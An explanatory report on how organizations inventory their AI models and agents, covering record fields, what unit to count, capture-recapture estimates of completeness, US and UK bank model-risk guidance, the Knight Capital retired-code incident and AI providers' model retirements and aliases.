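# Keeping Track of Every AI Model and Agent a Large Organization Runs

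## What an AI inventory records and how to test whether it is complete

An AI inventory is an organization's list of its AI models or systems, with facts about each one. Banks have kept such lists of their statistical models for more than a decade. Government agencies, AI developers and other companies now keep them too.

When a model turns out to be faulty, or its supplier withdraws it, somebody has to find every place where it runs. To make that possible, an inventory must record what is running, where, for whom, under whose responsibility and since when. NIST, the US standards institute, gives sample questions in the playbook for its AI risk framework, including when a model was last refreshed and how many models the organization has deployed. NIST adds that a partial inventory may not provide the value of a full one. For example, a list of 400 models can show when each of them was last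 refreshed, but it gives the number deployed only if no model is missing.

Canada's financial regulator, OSFI, will apply its *Guideline E-23* to banks and insurers from May 1, 2027. The guideline lists the minimum fields to record for a model that carries more than negligible risk. An agent, which is a model connected to tools so it can carry out a task over many steps, needs a longer record, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes one.

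| Question | Fields for a model (OSFI) | Fields for an agent (*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*) |
|---|---|---|
| What is running? | ID, name, version, origin (in-house or vendor) | Unique identifier, model and runtime, allowed tools, memory stores |
| Where? | None | Deployment environment |
| For whom? | Approved uses | Business purpose, allowed users |
| Under whose responsibility? | Owner, developer, reviewer, approver | Owner, operator, issuer of the identity |
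| Since when? | Date of deployment into production | Creation time |

The empty cell means a bank could meet the Canadian minimum and still be unable to tell from its inventory which servers or cloud accounts run a given model.

### What to count

"Model" has no settled meaning. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, and found that many of them blurred the boundary between a model and a system. They propose defining a model as trained parameters and an architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface. OSFI defines a model much more broadly, as any application of assumptions or statistical techniques that turns input data into results, so an old credit-scoring formula counts.

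Suppose an insurer licenses one language model and uses it across the business. Its count depends on the unit.

| Unit | What counts as one | The insurer's count |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One set of trained parameters with its architecture, across its releases | 1 |
| Version | One fixed release of the model | 2 |
| Deployment | The model made available in a particular setting, such as the customer website | 12 |
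| Use case | One application of AI to one task, such as summarizing claim letters | 20 |
| Agent | The model connected to tools for multi-step tasks | 5 |
| Session | One run of an agent from start to finish | About 2,000 a day |

Each number correctly answers the question "how much AI does the company run?", but each serves a different need. If the supplier withdraws the older version, the insurer must know which of the 12 deployments still call it. If a customer disputes a rejected claim, the insurer needs to identify the use case. If an agent deletes the wrong file, the insurer needs to find the session and trace it to the agent and the person who started it. This tracing is called attribution, and it depends on logs because a session may end before anyone could write an inventory entry for it.

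Agents can also copy themselves. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that spawns seventeen copies to fix a slow internet connection, and ask whether that makes one agent or eighteen. They distinguish "thin" identity, which ties every action to a human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AIs into separate, lasting agents with coherent goals. They argue that the law will need both. An inventory probably needs only thin identity. It matters little whether the company records one agent or eighteen, as long as it can trace every copy's actions to a named person and counts the same way everywhere.

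Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, gathered 8,368 records covering 72 countries. Depending on the source, a record described a system, a use case or an application, so they did not treat the number of records as a measure of how much AI a government uses.

### The record over a model's life

A model's entry should be created at the design stage, before the model does any work, with an ID, a purpose, an owner, a developer and a provisional risk rating. After review and approval, it should also list the reviewer, the approver, the approved uses, the known limitations and the next review date. OSFI wants the review to be independent of the developers, so the reviewer and the developer should be different people. Once the model is deployed, the entry should also include the version, the deployment date, where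 the model runs and the systems it depends on or feeds.

Inventory records go stale when the systems they describe change. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a readiness guide for organizations outside the EU, recommends an update whenever the system, model, vendor or intended purpose changes. Ordinary software usually changes through a new code release, and the release process can prompt somebody to correct the entry. An agent can change without a release. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email, files or payments, with no change to its code. The paper therefore recommends a fresh approval, or a narrower scope, each time someone adds a tool.

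Owners also change jobs or leave, and their inventory entries then name the wrong person. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes that the inventory record each transfer of ownership and that owners periodically confirm their entries.

Retirement means taking a model or system out of service, including its code, access rights and dependants. OSFI expects an institution to warn the people affected, keep the old model and its documentation for a set period as a benchmark or fallback, and watch for effects on other systems. It also expects retired models to stay in the inventory for a reasonable time. NIST describes the same practice and points out that they may be needed in a later legal or security investigation.

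*Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes a design for retiring agents on Amazon's AgentCore service. After a grace period, the workflow drains the agent's traffic, the registry marks the agent as retired, and only then does the workflow decommission the runtime. The agent is therefore listed as retired for a while before its software is removed. An inventory should record both the date of the decision to retire an agent and the date somebody confirmed its removal. The trading firm Knight Capital suffered ruinous losses in 2012 when code it had stopped using, but never removed from its servers, ran again.

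### Declaration, discovery and registration gates

Declaration means asking people to report what they use. OSFI lists surveying the institution as one way to identify new models. Surveys miss AI that staff do not recognize, such as a feature that arrives in an update to the accounting software. They also miss doubtful cases. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) points out that no classification sorts every case cleanly, and two careful managers can give different answers about the same tool. Systems without an owner go unreported because nobody is asked about them. Surveys also miss shadow AI, which staff use without the organization's approval or knowledge. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites industry data in which 66% of enterprise employees had used unauthorized AI tools. A better questionnaire helps find embedded features but does little to reveal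 tools that staff would rather not mention. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* proposes that organizations cover in-house systems, purchased systems, AI inside other software and general-purpose services.

Discovery means searching logs, networks, devices, accounts and bills for traces of AI. *Governing at Machine Speed* proposes a scanner that would monitor network traffic, calls to AI services, access grants and browser extensions, and identify unknown AI by its patterns of interaction and response times. *AI Trust OS* (2026) proposes software that reads the records in monitoring platforms such as LangSmith and Datadog and adds any unlisted AI systems it finds to the inventory.

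Both are designs, and both can find only what is visible in the places they search. A monitoring platform has no records of a system that its developers never connected to it. A model that runs offline on a laptop makes no calls to an outside service, and a forecasting model that runs once a year will probably be idle on the day of the search. Discovery also provides little information about what a system is for or who owns it. It can show that a service account sent 40,000 requests to a language model last week, but someone still has to find out why.

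A registration gate is a technical rule that denies an AI system credentials and computing power until it is listed in the inventory. Gates often rely on an agent registry, a software service that gives each agent an identity and records its owner, permissions and status. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Microsoft's version, Entra Agent ID, which requires every agent identity to have a human sponsor, either a person or a group, accountable for the agent's purpose and lifecycle. In the AgentCore design, an agent enters the registry as a draft and advances only if its evaluation results support it. Users and other agents can find it by search only after it is published. But draft agents already run, because they have to be tested, so an inventory that counts only published agents will be incomplete.

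A gate misses anything that can run without passing through it. That includes systems that predate the gate, agents that use an employee's login, work done on a personal account or in another company's cloud, and AI features that a vendor turns on in an already approved product. A gate can also leave too many entries in the inventory, because people register projects and then abandon them.

A company that uses all three methods will find more models and agents than one that uses a single method, but all three can miss the same model. For example, a contractor who runs a small model on a private laptop probably won't declare it, creates no traffic to discover, and needs no credentials from the company.

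### Completeness, accuracy and timeliness

OSFI asks for an inventory that is comprehensive, accurate and kept up to date. An inventory can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Completeness is the share of running AI models and agents that appear in the inventory. Accuracy is the share of entries that are correct. Timeliness is the delay between a real change and the matching update to the inventory.

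An auditor can measure accuracy directly. If the auditor picks 50 of an inventory's 400 entries at random, checks each against the real system and finds 45 correct, the inventory is about 90% accurate. The five bad entries might include a model that someone switched off a year ago, or a row with no owner. Empty fields are common in public registers. Das and Guha found that the US federal inventory covered 21 of their 23 kinds of information, but that agencies had filled in only 54.9% of the available fields on average. To measure timeliness, the auditor can compare the date each system went live with the date it was added to the inventory.

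Neither check tests whether the inventory is complete, because an auditor who starts from it sees only the entries it contains. Finding missing entries requires a second source.

### Estimating what neither list contains

Biologists met this problem with fish. In the 1890s the Danish scientist Carl Georg Johannes Petersen estimated the number of plaice in a fjord by a method now called capture-recapture: catch some fish, mark and release them, catch some more, and see how many of the second catch carry a mark. Statisticians later applied it to lists of people. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* uses it to estimate how many deaths at work Norwegian registers had missed, with this formula:

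N = n1 × n2 / m

Here n1 is the number of entries on the first list, n2 the number on the second, m the number on both, and N the estimated total. If the two lists are independent, the share of the second list that also appears on the first, m / n2, should be about the same as the share of the total that appears on the first, n1 / N. Solving for N gives the formula.

Suppose a company's staff declare 300 AI systems, a search finds 500, and 200 are on both lists. The estimated total is 300 × 500 / 200 = 750. The two lists together hold 300 + 500 − 200 = 600 different systems, so about 150 are on neither.

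| | Discovered | Not discovered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Not declared | 300 | 150 (estimate) | 450 (estimate) |
| Total | 500 | 250 (estimate) | 750 (estimate) |

A list's completeness is the number of systems on it divided by the estimated total. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* applies the same calculation to disease reports. The declared list contained 40% of the estimated 750 systems, the discovery list 67%, and the two together 80%. The estimate of 750 has a 95% margin of error of about ±46 from chance alone.

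That margin assumes the method's conditions hold. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives four of them: the sources are independent, the matching is correct, every case has the same chance of capture, and nothing enters or leaves the population between counts. Because of the last condition, sessions can't be the unit counted, and both lists must describe the same date.

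Matching records is harder than it sounds. The survey may list a "claims assistant" that appears in the search as a service account with a string of digits for a name. If the company fails to recognize 50 of the 200 matches, m falls to 150 and the estimate rises to 1,000. Das and Guha compared national registers with Public Sector Tech Watch, a repository that covers many countries. They did not estimate totals, but their counts can be used in the formula. For Norway, 179 and 65 records with 48 in common give a believable estimate of about 242 systems. For the Netherlands, 1,507 and 168 records with 9 in common give about 28,000, which is implausible. Das and Guha warn that differences in language, naming and reporting units may have hidden true matches.

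Independence is the condition that matters most for AI. Systems that staff leave out of a survey are often hard for a search to find for the same reasons: they run on private accounts or devices, or they have no owner. Suppose the company above has another 250 such systems that neither method can reach. The true total is then 1,000, with 400 systems on neither list, but n1, n2 and m don't change, so the formula still gives 750. The formula can only account for systems that had some chance of appearing on each list, so the estimate is too low when hidden systems can't appear on either. The company should therefore treat 750 as a probable minimum.

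The estimate can also come out too high if the security team searches only where nobody has declared anything, because the two lists then overlap less. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes both errors and recommends using at least three sources, because with only two lists you can't check whether they are independent.

The US Census Bureau's *Decision on Intercensal Population Estimates* (2003) shows the size of the effect in a real count. The Bureau checked its 2000 census against a follow-up survey, knowing that people missed by the census might also be more likely to be missed by the survey. Correcting for this changed the Bureau's estimate for non-Hispanic Black people from a 0.53% overcount to a 1.84% undercount. The correction used the known ratio of men to women, which came from outside both counts. A company might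 be able to use supplier invoices as a similar outside source.

More elaborate statistics help only to a limited extent. Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues (2016), in *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology*, simulated populations of 5,000 cases under eight scenarios and tried five kinds of estimator on three overlapping lists. Every kind was biased in at least one scenario. In the most complicated scenario, the better methods came within 20 to 30% of the true number of cases.

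A cleaner remedy is to make the second list a random sample, which Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025) call an "anchor stream" in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*. Random selection makes the two lists independent, however lopsided the first one is. In their example, staff reviewed the medical records of 200 randomly chosen breast cancer patients in Atlanta to see how many recurrences the routine reports had missed.

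A company could pick 100 of its 2,000 teams at random and examine each one thoroughly, with interviews and a look at the devices. In the case with 250 hidden systems, those teams would have about 50 AI systems, of which about 15 are on the declared list and 35 are not. Because the sample covers 5% of teams, 35 undeclared systems suggest about 700 in the whole company. Adding the 300 declared ones gives the correct total of 1,000. The margin of error is wide, roughly 225 either way, and wider if undeclared systems cluster in a few teams. The method also needs a full list of teams and a search good enough to find what people have hidden. It would still miss the contractor's laptop if the contractor belongs to no team.

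## Model inventories at US banks, 2011 to 2026

US supervisors have told banks in some detail what a model inventory should record. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and on validating models in 2000. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve published the much broader *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. In April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with looser guidance that does not cover generative AI or agents.

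### What SR 11-7 asked for

Under SR 11-7, a model was any quantitative method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be judgments, so a formula that combined a loan officer's ratings of a business into a risk score would count as a model. The officer's written opinion would not count, because it is not a quantitative estimate.

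The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted the inventory to cover models that were in use, under development or recently retired. Each business line could keep its own list, but one party had to keep a list for the whole firm, because models can fail together. If ten models rely on the same unemployment forecast, a bad forecast makes all ten less accurate, and separate departments may not notice the connection.

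The agencies also said that any variation of a model that needed its own validation, meaning a check of whether it works as intended, should have its own inventory entry, with cross-references to the other variations.

Model owners, control staff and auditors shared the work of managing a bank's models. The owner, normally in the business unit that used the model, was responsible for its use and performance and had to identify new or changed models promptly. Control staff managed the independent validation and could restrict a model's use or grant temporary exceptions to the usual validation procedures, with safeguards such as deadlines. Internal auditors checked whether owners and control staff followed the bank's policies, and assessed whether the inventory was accurate and complete.

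The inventory therefore depended mainly on owners declaring their models. If an owner did not think of a tool as a model, the control staff had nothing to validate. Auditors were supposed to find such gaps, but the agencies gave them no method. One possible method is to trace each number in the bank's capital plan back to the calculation that produced it, then check whether the inventory includes that calculation. The capital plan gives the auditor a second source that does not depend on what owners chose to report.

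### A credit model from proposal to retirement

Suppose that in 2012 a bank wants a model to estimate how likely a small business is to default on a loan within a year. The head of small-business lending becomes the model's owner and writes a statement of purpose. The bank then adds the model to its inventory as a model under development.

The developers fit the model to ten years of the bank's own loans. They have few records for restaurants, so they buy data from a vendor and document the substitution. They test how the model would behave in a deep recession and how errors in its output would affect a second model, which uses that output to set the bank's reserves against bad loans.

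A validator who did not build the model then examines its theory, data and test results. The validator finds it unreliable for businesses less than two years old, and the control staff restrict its use. When loan officers start using the model in March 2013, its entry might look like this:

| What SR 11-7 asked banks to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose and products | Probability of default within 12 months, for small-business loans |
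| Actual or expected use | About 10,000 loans a year |
| Restrictions on use | Not for businesses less than two years old |
| Inputs, their sources and underlying components | Tax returns from the applicant; a credit score from a vendor's model |
| Outputs and their intended use | A probability, for loan decisions and for the reserve model |
| Condition and last update | Working properly; updated February 2013 |
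| Exceptions to policy | None |
| People responsible | The named developer and validator |
| Validation dates | Completed February 2013; next due February 2014 |
| Expected period of validity | Until the end of 2015 |

A year later, the validator back-tests the model by comparing its forecasts with what happened. The model put the average chance of default at 2%, so the bank expected 200 defaults among 10,000 loans, but it counted 260. If defaults were independent of each other, the number would fall between about 173 and 227 in 95% of years. Defaults tend to come together when the economy weakens, so the true range is wider, and the validator has to work out whether the model is faulty or the year was bad. If the model is faulty, the developers adjust it and compare the old and new versions against real outcomes, and an independent reviewer checks the change. The owner then updates the model's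 inventory entry.

Next, the equipment-leasing department starts using the model for leases. If the department tells the control staff, the lease version will probably need its own validation and inventory entry. If it tells nobody, the inventory can still list every model the bank has, but it will omit this use, and anyone who consults it will think the bank uses the model only for loans.

The vendor's credit score is also easy to overlook, because a score that comes inside purchased lending software has no developer at the bank to declare it. The agencies expected banks to treat vendor models much like their own, which included obtaining evidence of how the vendor developed them, validating the bank's own use of them, and planning for the vendor's withdrawal. The agencies also wanted banks to write down how they select vendor models and who takes part, so a bank could add the inventory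 entry when it buys the software.

In 2016 the bank replaces the model. The old entry stays in the inventory, marked as recently retired, so the people who run the reserve model can see that one of their inputs is gone. But the list of facts to record did not include the servers where a model runs, so the entry can't show whether anyone removed the old code, which Knight Capital had failed to do.

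### What changed in April 2026

By 2025 the guidance was almost 15 years old. The Consumer Bankers Association, a US lobby group, told the White House science office that the guidance was still an effective foundation for managing model risk, including for AI, but argued that clarifying it would reduce barriers to AI adoption (CBA, 2025).

The three agencies issued the replacement on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve published it as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC also withdrew its handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

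The agencies now define a model as a "complex" quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. They dropped mathematical theories from the definition. They also excluded simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and rule-based software that doesn't use statistical, economic or financial theory.

Regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may still matter to a smaller bank that relies on many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking.

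The agencies also stated that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They added in a footnote that they may still act when poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices, and the accounting firm KPMG reads the guidance the same way. An examiner who finds 200 models missing from a bank's inventory therefore can't criticize the bank merely for departing from the guidance, but would have to connect the omissions to a violation or an unsafe or unsound practice.

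The Federal Reserve and the other agencies now give inventories a single paragraph. They describe keeping comprehensive information on models in use or under development as common industry practice, and say that an effective inventory holds enough information to understand the risks of each model and of all the models together. They no longer mention retired models, a party responsible for the firm-wide list, or the specific facts to record. They still ask internal auditors to evaluate whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective, but no longer tell them to assess whether the inventory is complete.

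The agencies also allow lighter treatment of models that a bank considers immaterial. Materiality depends on a model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much its output affects business decisions. The bank may need only to identify an immaterial model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

The effect of the new definition is easiest to see in a single lending department:

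| Tool | Under the 2011 definition | Under the 2026 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model of loan defaults | A model | A model |
| Spreadsheet that adds a 10% safety margin to forecast losses | Probably a model, because it applies an assumption to produce an estimate | Excluded as simple arithmetic |
| Machine-learning system that scores transactions for fraud | A model | A model |
| Language model that summarizes an applicant's accounts in words | Probably not a model, because its output is text | Excluded as generative AI |
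| Agent that collects documents, runs the default model and approves small loans | Unclear | The agent is excluded, but the default model still counts |

The 2011 definition required a quantitative output, so it was already unclear whether it covered language models. The new guidance explicitly excludes them. In the last row, the bank's inventory could fully describe the default model without mentioning the agent that acts on the model's results.

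### Generative AI and agents

The agencies said they excluded generative and agentic AI because these technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving". They left each bank to choose suitable controls under its own risk management practices. In its April bulletin, the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. The agencies do not seem to have published the request by early December 2026.

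State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect AI, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. State attorneys general asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. Citing unnamed sources, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three federal regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI. The regulators asked whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems, which a bank would struggle to answer without a list of its agents.

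On November 4 the OCC (2026) issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence", the term it now uses for AI after a recent executive order. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out. It assesses risk by the consequences of failure, the power given to the system and the degree of human oversight. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. This example is hard to reconcile with the April definition of a model, which depends on complexity and excludes many rule-based systems.

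The framework also reintroduces inventories as an option. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank's governance "may be supported by a complete inventory", which may link each system's permitted uses to its owner, origin, degree of autonomy, monitoring and backup arrangements. The firm adds that the framework creates no new regulatory expectations or enforceable requirements. An examiner may therefore ask for a list of agents, but a bank without one has not broken a rule in either document.

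### What supervisors have found

There is little public evidence of how complete bank inventories are, because supervisors usually share their findings only with the bank. The United Kingdom has a more formal system of checks, but it too produces few public results.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations in *SS1/23* (2023) for UK banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. The accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2023) summarizes the first of its five principles as model identification and risk classification. The PRA (2023) expected each firm to assess itself before the policy took effect on May 17, 2024, repeat the assessment at least once a year, and give the results to its board. A UK bank's board should therefore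 know about any gaps the bank's staff have found, but outsiders generally won't.

The consultancy Grant Thornton predicts in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* that some firms will find gaps in the upkeep of their inventories, especially firms that documented their stress-test models only well enough for someone to reproduce the results. This forecast concerns the upkeep of entries more than models missing from the list.

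The PRA has also kept a broader definition of a model than the US agencies. It still includes deterministic quantitative methods, which always give the same output for the same input, after some firms commented on their inclusion, according to PwC's *PRA confirms model risk principles for banks*. A spreadsheet that a US bank can now ignore may therefore belong in a UK bank's inventory. The UK also approaches AI differently. At a roundtable in October 2025, the Bank of England (2025) treated AI as part of model risk management by asking firms whether their existing frameworks under SS1/23 were sufficient to deal with its risks.

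### Listing everything or only what is material

The strongest reason to list everything is that a bank can't judge whether a model is material until it knows the model exists. The US agencies partly accept this, since they still expect banks to identify the models they consider immaterial. But the agencies' definition of a model excludes simple spreadsheets, regardless of how material they are. A spreadsheet that adjusts house prices for inflation may look trivial on its own but feed a dozen mortgage models.

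Materiality also changes. The credit model in the example became more important when the leasing department adopted it, and nobody would have reviewed its rating unless the department reported the new use. An owner who helps rate a model also has a reason to call it immaterial, because a low rating means less work. The Federal Reserve and OCC described a similar incentive in 2011, warning that users are less likely to challenge a model whose results favor them.

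The banks argue that documentation and validation take skilled people, and that time spent on a minor spreadsheet is time away from the model used to set the bank's capital. They also argue that a very long list is harder to keep accurate, because if owners must confirm thousands of entries a year, many will probably approve them without looking.

Much of that work comes after a bank lists a model. Suppose a bank has 3,000 tools that meet a broad definition of a model, 400 of them material. Suppose also that a short entry takes an hour a year to maintain and a validation takes 100 hours.

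| Policy | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| List and validate only the 400 material tools | 40,400 |
| List all 3,000, validate the 400 | 43,000 |
| List and validate all 3,000 | 303,000 |

On these figures, listing every tool adds about 6% to the work required by the least demanding policy, while validating every tool multiplies it by more than seven. The table leaves out the work of finding the tools, but a bank has to do most of that work anyway to learn which 400 are material. The better policy is therefore probably a short entry for every tool and full treatment for the material ones. It might also make the inventory more complete, because owners have less reason to hide a spreadsheet if declaring it takes an hour and does not lead to validation. Canada's Guideline E-23 is a similar compromise.

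The case for listing everything is stronger for agents. A registration gate can create an agent's entry automatically, so listing it takes little work. Judging which agents are material is harder than judging which credit models are, because an agent's materiality can change whenever somebody gives it a new tool. A company can also have many more agents than its managers expect. One that had approved 300 agents found 18,000.

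## Knight Capital and the retired code that was still installed

An inventory can also omit a system because everyone believes it is gone. Knight Capital Americas, a US stockbroker, stopped using a trading function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. On August 1, 2012, the code ran again, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

Power Peg followed rules its programmers had written and used no AI. It is still probably the best documented case of a forgotten automated system, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, published detailed findings from its investigation in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

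### How the old code came to run

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems, SMARS, took in customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. When Power Peg was in use, a counter tracked how much of each customer's order Knight had filled. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, Power Peg stopped sending orders once the counter reached 1,000.

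In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code and did not retest Power Peg. Because of the move, Power Peg would keep sending orders without limit if anything activated it, which did not happen for seven years.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors, due to start on August 1. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no switch. Setting it to "yes" had once activated Power Peg and would now activate the new code. Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code in stages on its eight SMARS servers, but a technician failed to copy it to one of them. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

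At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, one of Knight's systems began sending automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, so staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders for customer requests that Knight had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, or roughly 19,000 per order.

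Senior staff saw positions growing in one account, but the account held trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell which system was responsible. While looking for the fault, Knight removed the new code from the seven working servers. Orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight traded 397 million shares in the 45 minutes before it stopped the orders. By then it held about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock in 80 companies and had sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. These positions eventually cost it more than $460 million. Knight also paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

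### Knight's own list of systems

Knight's compliance department did start a list in 2011, describing the systems that traded on the markets and the controls on them. An early draft left out the Electronic Trading Group, which produced much of Knight's trading. The Lead Market Making desk was missing until July 2012, even though it had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 by mistakenly using test data to generate live quotes.

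A complete list of systems would probably still have missed Power Peg, because it was a function inside SMARS, which was in daily use. The SEC found that Knight's reviews never considered whether the firm needed controls on unused code. It concluded that a simple double-check of the July installation could have prevented the losses, and that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the problem with the counter.

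### Six steps for retiring a system

Deleting Power Peg in 2003 would have prevented the accident. The case suggests six steps for retiring an automated system, which also apply to AI models:

| Step | What happened at Knight | What to do with an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Find what depends on it | Knight moved a counter that Power Peg relied on and did not retest | List every application, agent and fine-tuned version that uses the model |
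| Stop its traffic | Knight stopped using Power Peg, then reused the flag that activated it | Move each application to a replacement and block calls to the old model |
| Revoke its credentials | The servers kept their market access, which SMARS still needed | Cancel keys and accounts that nothing else needs |
| Remove it from every machine | Knight left the code in place for nine years, then missed one server in eight | Delete it from servers, laptops and container images |
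| Verify | Nobody compared the eight servers | Have a second person check each machine and watch for new calls |
| Keep the record | Knight's list of systems was incomplete | Record who confirmed the removal, and when |

If a company deletes a model before finding the systems that depend on it, the company learns about those systems when they fail. A safer way to find the last few is to block the model for an hour on a quiet day, see what stops working, and then restore it.

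Credentials need their own step because they can outlast the system that used them. A key for a provider's service often works with several models, so an abandoned application may still hold a working key after its model is gone. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that since September 2026 customers have been able to set expiry dates on new keys, and administrators have been able to impose a maximum lifetime. Someone still has to cancel keys with no expiry date, which is harder when nobody owns the agent that uses them.

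A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers faces much the same problem as Knight, because a copy can survive on a forgotten machine. If the company instead pays to use a provider's model, the provider removes the model on its own schedule, and any application that still calls it stops working.

### When a provider retires a model

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for Claude models. OpenAI announced only three months ahead that it would end GPT-4o in its API, the interface customers' software uses to call a model. OpenAI's schedule gave no reason for the shorter notice.

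The same model can also have several end dates. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February but left it in the API. Business and education customers could keep using it until April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT tailored to a task.

| Model | Where customers use it | End date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT | February 13, 2026 |
| GPT-4o | Custom GPTs of business and education customers | April 3, 2026 |
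| GPT-4o | OpenAI's API | January 14, 2027 |
| GPT-5 and o3 | OpenAI's API | December 11, 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's API | November 30, 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service | Set by Amazon |

An inventory that gives each model a single retirement date will therefore be wrong for some of its deployments.

In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied how often developers meet these deadlines by searching GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, for changes that moved an application off a retired model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An estimated 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date. Of the late moves that two reviewers confirmed as genuine, 40% were repairs to a working product and 45% were planned changes that didn't mention a failure.

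Many GitHub projects are small, and a large company may do better. But applications that nobody ever fixed don't appear in Kim's data.

Kim's results suggest several reasons why developers missed the retirement date. In 94% of cases they had written the model's name into the source code, and in 26% they had to change it in three or more files. The warning email could also go to the wrong person, such as a contractor who had created the key and since left. Several developers learned of the retirement only when their application returned an error. Some projects sent all their calls through a shared layer of software, which made the change smaller, but 70% of these projects still made the change late.

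Longer notice seems to help. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice before retiring models, and about 89% of moves away from them were late. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, and 13% of moves were late. The comparison isn't perfect, because leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code, which may have led developers to plan ahead. Across the OpenAI and Anthropic retirements, Kim's estimates imply that doubling the notice is associated with 60 to 65% lower odds of a late move.

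Shutting down a model can be a crude way to find unlisted applications, because they fail and somebody complains. But in about 8% of the genuine moves, the application had hidden the failure. One program for identifying dog breeds labeled every dog a golden retriever when its model was missing. An application like that could stay off the inventory long after its model was gone.

Usage records give a company a better chance of finding such applications in advance. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by API key and model, and OpenAI added a breakdown by key in August 2026. Suppose a company's inventory lists nine applications that call GPT-5, but the usage records for November show calls from eleven keys. The company has until December 11 to find the owners of the other two. A twelfth application, which runs only on December 31 to prepare annual accounts, will fail because it made no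 calls in November and so doesn't appear in those records. OpenAI's email may not help either, since it goes to customers who are "actively using" the model.

The breakdown is useful only if each application has its own key. If all eleven shared one, the records would show a single line.

### When a model's name changes meaning

On the morning of August 1, the same flag activated the new code on seven of Knight's servers and Power Peg on the eighth. A model's name can similarly refer to different versions at different times if it is an alias, which the provider can point to a newer version. Other names identify one fixed version.

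OpenAI's *Chat Latest* describes an alias of this kind, `chat-latest`, which points to a model currently used in ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced the name on May 5, 2026 and announced further releases under it on May 28, June 24, August 6 and October 7. If a company tested the model on May 10 and entered `chat-latest` in its inventory, then by October its application would be running a model the company had never tested, even though its code and inventory hadn't changed.

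OpenAI published the dates of these changes but did not name the version behind each one. But when it moved the alias `gpt-realtime-mini` to a version dated December 15, 2025, in January, it named both the new version and the old one, so customers could correct their records or stay on the version they had tested. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that only two of nine providers publish a central list of the versions their aliases point to.

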